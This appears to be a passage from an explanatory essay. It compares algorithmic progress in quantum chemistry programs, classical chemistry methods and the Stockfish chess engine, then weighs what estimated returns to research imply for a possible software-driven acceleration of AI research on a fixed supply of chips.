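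Better compilation, the translation of an algorithm into gates and error-correction steps, has added smaller savings. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* simplified the additions and merged some rotations in the 2025 program. These changes cut the program's estimated run time for the larger model from 8.7 hours to 7.8 on the same hardware.

*Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) reports much larger speed-ups for the larger model, of 427 times over the original tensor hypercontraction and 278 times over a version with partial symmetry shifts. However, these figures include the effect of a form of compilation designed for machines that can connect distant qubits, so they do not measure the algorithm alone.

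### Fewer physical qubits

In 2026, Low and colleagues kept the hardware assumptions fixed and found ways to pack logical qubits more densely. The least-used qubits stay in compact, slow-to-access storage until the program needs them. Their smallest design for the 54-orbital model needs 36 times fewer physical qubits than the 2025 estimate, but runs for up to a month instead of 2.7 hours, so it uses about seven times as many qubit-hours. The design with 1.1 million qubits needs about a third of the qubits and less than half the run time of the 2025 estimate.

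The factor of 36 also depends on the baseline. Compared with a combination of techniques that other researchers had already published, the smallest design saves only a factor of 3.6.

Kroell and colleagues need far fewer physical qubits because they use different hardware, called cat qubits. Qubits can suffer two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. Cat qubits make bit flips extremely rare, so a simpler error-correcting code can handle the phase flips. At equal run times, Low and colleagues' surface-code designs need 15 to 39 times as many physical qubits as the cat-qubit designs. The algorithm is nearly the same, and Kroell and colleagues' version for the smaller model uses six times as many Toffoli gates as the 2025 program.

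The main estimate assumes a bit-flip rate of about 10<sup>−16</sup>. If the rate is 10<sup>−11</sup>, the smaller model needs about 12,100 cat qubits instead of 6,808.

### Ordinary computers catch up

While the quantum estimates fell, chemists improved algorithms for ordinary computers. According to Kroell and colleagues, the 2019 paper that introduced the larger model also showed that ordinary computers could handle the smaller one. The original benchmark therefore stopped requiring a quantum computer after only two years.

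The larger one lasted until *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated its energy with an uncertainty of about 1.25 kcal/mol. Earlier calculations had left an error of about 63 kcal/mol. Zhai and colleagues realised that each low-energy state of FeMoco is fairly simple by itself, and that the hard part is finding the right one. They started from 78,750 guesses, ranked them with fast methods and passed the best on to more accurate ones.

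Two independent methods gave estimates of the final energy that differed by only 0.6 kcal/mol. One was a form of coupled cluster that includes excitations of four electrons at once. The other was the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which compresses the electrons' quantum state and becomes more accurate as it keeps more detail.

Both results rely on extrapolation, and no theory guarantees its accuracy. The best DMRG energy without extrapolation was 8.8 kcal/mol above the estimated answer. Low and colleagues object that such methods offer no guarantee and may not remain practical for larger molecules. Phase estimation can guarantee its accuracy for a given set of basis functions, as Castaldo and Reiher point out, though it needs a good starting state.

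The comparison depends heavily on how much a guarantee of accuracy matters. At the full speed of the Frontier supercomputer, the DMRG calculations used for the extrapolation would take 46 seconds. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolation would take an estimated 22.9 hours, compared with 8.6 hours for the 2025 quantum algorithm. The Frontier times are also idealised, because Zhai and colleagues did not run their calculations there.

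Koh and colleagues compared costs using a cloud price of about 4 cents per core-hour for ordinary processors and $7,000 per hour for the quantum computer. At those prices, the DMRG calculations would cost about $114,000 with extrapolation and $168 million without it, and the quantum calculation would cost $232,000 by their own estimate. But $7,000 per hour is the current price of a machine with 36 qubits, and the quantum calculation would need millions of qubits.

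They also ran a third kind of algorithm for ordinary computers on seven molecular models, including FeMoco. It was cheaper than the quantum computer for six of them. For FeMoco, the quantum computer would be cheaper only if it cost less per hour than a threshold of $721 to $12,114, depending on how they extrapolated the ordinary calculation.

A poor calculation on an ordinary computer can make a problem seem harder than it is. Koh and colleagues found that published DMRG energies for two models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, were too high by 20 and 14 kcal/mol. The calculations appeared to have converged but had reached the wrong state. Koh and colleagues found the lower energies by rerunning DMRG with different settings.

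### When might quantum computers win?

Gundlach and colleagues forecast the first year in which a quantum computer would do a calculation more cheaply than each standard method. They considered two rates at which the amount of computation phase estimation needs might grow with the number of basis functions, *N*.

| Ordinary method | If quantum cost grows as *N*³ | If quantum cost grows as *N*² |
|---|---|---|
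| Full configuration interaction | 2032 | 2031 |
| CCSD(T) | 2036 | 2034 |
| CCSD | 2044 | 2036 |
| MP2 | After 2050 | 2038 |
| Hartree–Fock | After 2050 | 2044 |
| Density functional theory | Never | After 2050 |

Full configuration interaction, the exact method whose running time grows exponentially, is the first method that quantum computers would overtake, because they need a large advantage in scaling to make up for their slow and expensive hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer is about 10<sup>13</sup> times slower than ordinary hardware of the same price. Ignoring prefactors and the extra computation needed for precision, a quantum algorithm that scales as *N*³, where *N* is the number of basis functions, would overtake an *N*⁶ method only beyond about 21,500 basis functions, but would need only 29 to overtake a method that scales as 4<sup>*N*</sup>.

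The dates for coupled cluster are probably too early for many molecules, because Gundlach and colleagues used the standard scaling exponents, and local methods such as DLPNO scale far better. Zhai and colleagues' result suggests that chemists can sometimes avoid full configuration interaction for the strongly correlated molecules that seemed to need it. Castaldo and Reiher add that hardly any chemical problem depends on a single highly accurate energy, so a useful quantum computer would have to do many calculations routinely.

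### Why an estimated saving is weaker evidence

ORCA's developers timed a 25-year-old version of their program against the current one, so their measurements included everything that affected the running time, even factors nobody had thought of. Estimates for quantum algorithms include only the factors that researchers put into their models. For example, Low and colleagues assume a perfect starting state and leave out the work of preparing it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that a realistic starting state would double the computation needed for FeMoco. Low and colleagues also simulated most of their error correction on ordinary computers, using about 0.9 million core-hours, but assumed rather than simulated how well its outermost layer would work.

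The hardware assumptions affect the estimates even more. The 2026 estimates for the 76-orbital model use closely related algorithms but range from 7,462 to 15.7 million physical qubits. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* reproduced the 2025 estimates of qubits and run time to within 3%, but it used the same hardware model, so the agreement confirms only the arithmetic.

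Gate counts are more reliable than run times, because researchers can count the gates in a program without running it. But a count may be too high if it relies on cautious assumptions about errors. When Wecker and colleagues simulated water on an ordinary computer, they found that the error from dividing time into steps usually shrank with the square of the step length, faster than the simple theory predicted. Low and colleagues also call their allowance for the precision of rotations very conservative and think the number of extra bits could possibly be halved.

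## What the gains cost in research and what they imply for AI

Software can get better on a fixed machine even when its developers need faster hardware to improve it. Swap tests and speed-up factors show only that later programs make better use of a given computer. They don't show that progress would have continued on old machines, because programmers might not have found the same improvements there. In most of the cases so far, programmers used increasing amounts of compute to look for improvements, test them and train networks.

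Chemistry programs for quantum computers are the closest example of progress without faster hardware, because researchers made them more efficient before any quantum computer could run them on a useful molecule. But those researchers had ordinary computers that kept getting faster.

### Fishtest's computing bill

Chess has the best record of how much compute the research took, because Stockfish's developers test their changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. According to *Stockfish (chess)*, an encyclopedia article, Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time by June 2026 to play over 10 billion games. If these are years on a single processor core, they amount to about 177 million core-hours, or about one core-minute per game. That is equivalent to about 1,500 cores running continuously for the 13 years since Fishtest started.

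Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first 12 months. Testing kept growing afterwards. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that the number of tests completed per day rose by 23% a year, a rate that would increase it about eightfold in a decade.

A small gain can take a lot of compute to confirm. The patch of May 2025 that gained 1.18 points needed about 209,000 games to pass. If each side uses about 15 seconds in a short game and 90 in a long one, the test took slightly more than one core-year. The gain was equivalent to making Stockfish about 2% faster. Hyatt's program Crafty ran about 170 times faster on one core of a 2010 processor than on an early Pentium. At that ratio, a single Pentium would have taken almost 180 years to play the same games while searching the same number of nodes.

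However, programmers in the 1990s could have tested their changes in the shorter searches their machines could run, where small improvements are easier to detect. In EvilNalu's experiment at very low speeds, a doubling of compute was worth about 170 points, compared with 38 for Stockfish 14 in one-minute games. A 2% speed-up would therefore gain about 4.5 times as many points at the low speeds. The number of games a test needs falls with the square of the gain, so a twentieth of the games would have been enough, and one Pentium could have played them in about three weeks.

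This rough calculation assumes that a patch is worth 2% at both speeds. If it is right, slow processors alone would not have prevented this kind of testing in the 1990s. Stockfish's neural network depended more clearly on newer hardware, because its training came to rely on Leela Chess Zero's much larger network, which no home computer of the 1990s could have run at a useful speed.

### Returns to research effort

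Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used Fishtest's records to estimate how much progress extra research effort brings. They fitted a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of efficiency = *θ* × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> × *I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the program's efficiency, *I* is the research effort at a given time and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become as the program gets better, and *λ* describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort. The return to research effort is *r* = *λ*/*β*. When effort grows steadily for a long time, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. If *r* is 2, for example, efficiency quadruples each time effort doubles.

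Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho measured effort by the number of Fishtest tests completed per day, which reflects the volunteers' computing and not the programmers' work. They measured efficiency by converting 255 ratings of Stockfish versions to compute, at 99 Elo points per doubling. They estimated *β* at 0.476, *λ* at 0.392 and *r* at 0.825. The standard error of *r* is 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

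Dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency, 55%, by that of testing, 23%, gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times as high. This shortcut treats all progress as the result of growing effort, although constant effort also brings progress. It works only if efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for long enough.

The data give some evidence that testing mattered. The model with testing beat one without it in a statistical test (*p* = 0.004) and predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better. But volunteers may offer more computers when Stockfish is already improving quickly, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found no way to correct for this.

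The estimate also depends on how many Elo points correspond to a doubling of compute. In this model, *r* is inversely proportional to that number. At 63 points per doubling, the rate in Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13, *r* would be 1.3 instead of 0.825. It would equal one at about 82 points per doubling, so these data cannot establish whether the true value is above or below one.

The fitted model also roughly predicts that if testing stopped growing, Stockfish would keep improving, but more and more slowly. By the time it was ten times as efficient as now, its efficiency would be growing at about a third of the present rate.

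### Why the threshold is one

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the number of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. If *r* is above one, the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the next doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* is below one, it takes longer.

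With the Stockfish estimates, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, the software would be about 1,000 times as efficient, and its efficiency would still be growing at 56% of its initial rate. With *r* at 1.2 and the same *β*, each doubling would take about 6% less time. In the long run, progress accelerates without limit only if *r* is above the threshold, but values just above and just below it produce similar growth for a long time.

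Stockfish cannot improve itself this way, because playing better chess does not help a program write patches. The estimate also measures research effort in computing power, which would stop growing if the supply of chips did. An *r* above one for Stockfish would therefore not show that AI research could accelerate on a fixed number of chips.

*Estimating Idea Production* gives estimates for four other fields, measuring effort by the number of people who published papers in each. For comparison, it estimates the return for productivity in the US economy.

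| Field | Measure of effort | Estimated *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| US economy | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if effort helps at all |

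The ranges are 90% intervals. Each of the four estimates based on author counts uses a single figure for the field's overall progress, so they depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and its data are weak because nobody measured the two-year doubling time behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho inferred that figure from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and the conclusion of Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

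### Estimates for image and language models

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in image recognition, or about 1.7-fold a year. Most estimates for language models are higher.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent estimates of algorithmic progress in AI. Some cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Others, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Anson Ho (2026), cover the whole process of building a model.

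| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pre-training | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pre-training | 2.5-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5-fold |
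| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues also mention a fixed target, the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms made training a model to that level 700 times as fast between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method, placing models and tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that never took the same tests. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

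Researchers usually estimate these gains with the residual method, which also counts better training data as algorithmic progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge believes better data accounts for most of the progress. Leela's contribution to Stockfish is similarly hard to classify as data or algorithms. Estimates since 2024 are also less certain because little is known about the compute used to train recent models.

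### Gains that appear only at large scale

The two rates from Gundlach and colleagues differ because some improvements save more compute in larger models. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM, for example, grew as the target became stricter. Gundlach and colleagues put that advantage at about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017. Other changes, such as switching between two common methods for adjusting a network's weights, seemed to save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

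This makes it hard to give a single figure for the transformer's contribution. Ho and colleagues estimated a roughly sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the progress over nine years, measured in doublings. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same change as 60-fold, so the factor depends heavily on how and at what scale one measures it.

The usual model of AI progress multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get capability. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

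capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If *T* is also 1,000, the same algorithms bring capability to a million. In a world like this, better algorithms would stop helping some time after compute stopped growing.

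Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for algorithms that suited the machines they had.

Chess shows a similar pattern. As Christiano expected, Stockfish's speed-up factor in Kominek's tests was larger at the higher level of play, but it was about 500 even at the lower level. In chess, at least, programmers working on fast computers found many improvements that also help on slow ones.

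If hardware stopped improving now, the algorithmic gains already found at today's scale would remain, but researchers might not be able to find new ones without larger training runs to reveal them.

### Could AI research speed up without more chips?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, which would cause an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this could happen through better software alone, without more chips. In their scenario, AI systems automate AI research and quickly develop better systems, which speed up the research further. They think the evidence on returns to research suggests that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

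Even full automation would not be enough if the return to research were below one.

A second objection is that AI researchers need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and 10% for final training runs. With a fixed number of chips, a company could run more AI researchers only by leaving fewer chips for their experiments, unless more efficient software reduced the compute needed for either.

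How much this objection matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget efficiently, that share measures how strongly research effort responds to extra labour. Doubling labour while keeping experiments constant would raise research effort by only 26%, and progress would accelerate only if *r* were above three, rather than one. The threshold would rise further if experiments became a tighter bottleneck as labour grew. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour replaces experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

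Eth and Davidson reply, in the summary of their paper, that algorithmic improvements have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If every doubling of efficiency allows twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold returns to one. More efficient training could also ease another bottleneck, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch.

This reply works only if experiments do not have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. The evidence on scale makes that doubtful for some discoveries. For example, small training runs alone would have shown much less of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Improvements that save the same proportion of compute at every scale are easier to find in small experiments.

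*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the acceleration with two factors besides the return to research: diminishing returns to many researchers working at once, and the distance to the limit of software efficiency. Even with *r* above one, an acceleration would end when software approached that limit.

A fast start could also fade because AI systems improve only part of the process. Suppose that AI can improve a step that uses half of training compute, but not the rest. Even if that step eventually takes no compute, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

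### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far AI research was from a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. By this they mean that progress speeds up without any growth in chips, human researchers or other outside inputs. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They calculated the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the return is about one. They measured capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many AI tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

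The available evidence suggested a productivity gain of about 9% per point on the index. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the feedback would have a little over half the required strength.

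Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point. Total research output would also rise by less than engineers' productivity, since research needs compute as well as labour.

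However, the 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9% estimate it is compared with. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, while research inputs only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would be high enough for an acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues calculated the return to research by dividing growth rates, a shortcut that overestimated the return almost threefold for Stockfish. A similar error here would nearly triple the threshold. In computer vision, the shortcut agreed closely with the more careful estimate, so the chess result does not show how large the error would be for AI.

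The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that, in tests of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the economists behind the estimate, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

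### Does the comparison with chess hold?

Chess enters this debate mainly through estimates of the return to research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on a 2024 source by Besiroglu and colleagues, which is apparently the study that estimated the return for Stockfish. Chess has the best data in that study, but its estimated return of 0.825 is the lowest of the five for software. The estimates above one come from fields with far less data. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration uses neither chess nor Go.

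Stockfish's developers have a fixed goal of beating the previous version. A game takes about a minute on one core and has an undisputed result, so the only obstacle to measuring a small gain is playing enough games. AI developers want systems that are good at many tasks, some of which are hard to judge. A single training experiment can be expensive, and a gain on one test may not carry over to practical work.

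Go programs are somewhat closer to AI research because they train large networks. KataGo used roughly one-fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation, which shows that a small project can find large efficiencies without matching its rival's hardware. But its developer started from a method that DeepMind had developed with thousands of chips, and he could generate unlimited training games whose results were certain under the rules of Go.

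Some AI research does resemble chess programming. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed target as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to conclude that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, though it calls this figure very uncertain. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or around three years of one person's work.

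METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already well-optimised version, but the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. An AI system may make fast progress while easy improvements remain, then leave the harder ones to people.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. Chess is a reasonable guide to the first kind of work. It is a much weaker one to the search for a network design as important as the transformer, because the full advantage of such a design might appear only in training runs too large to repeat for every idea.
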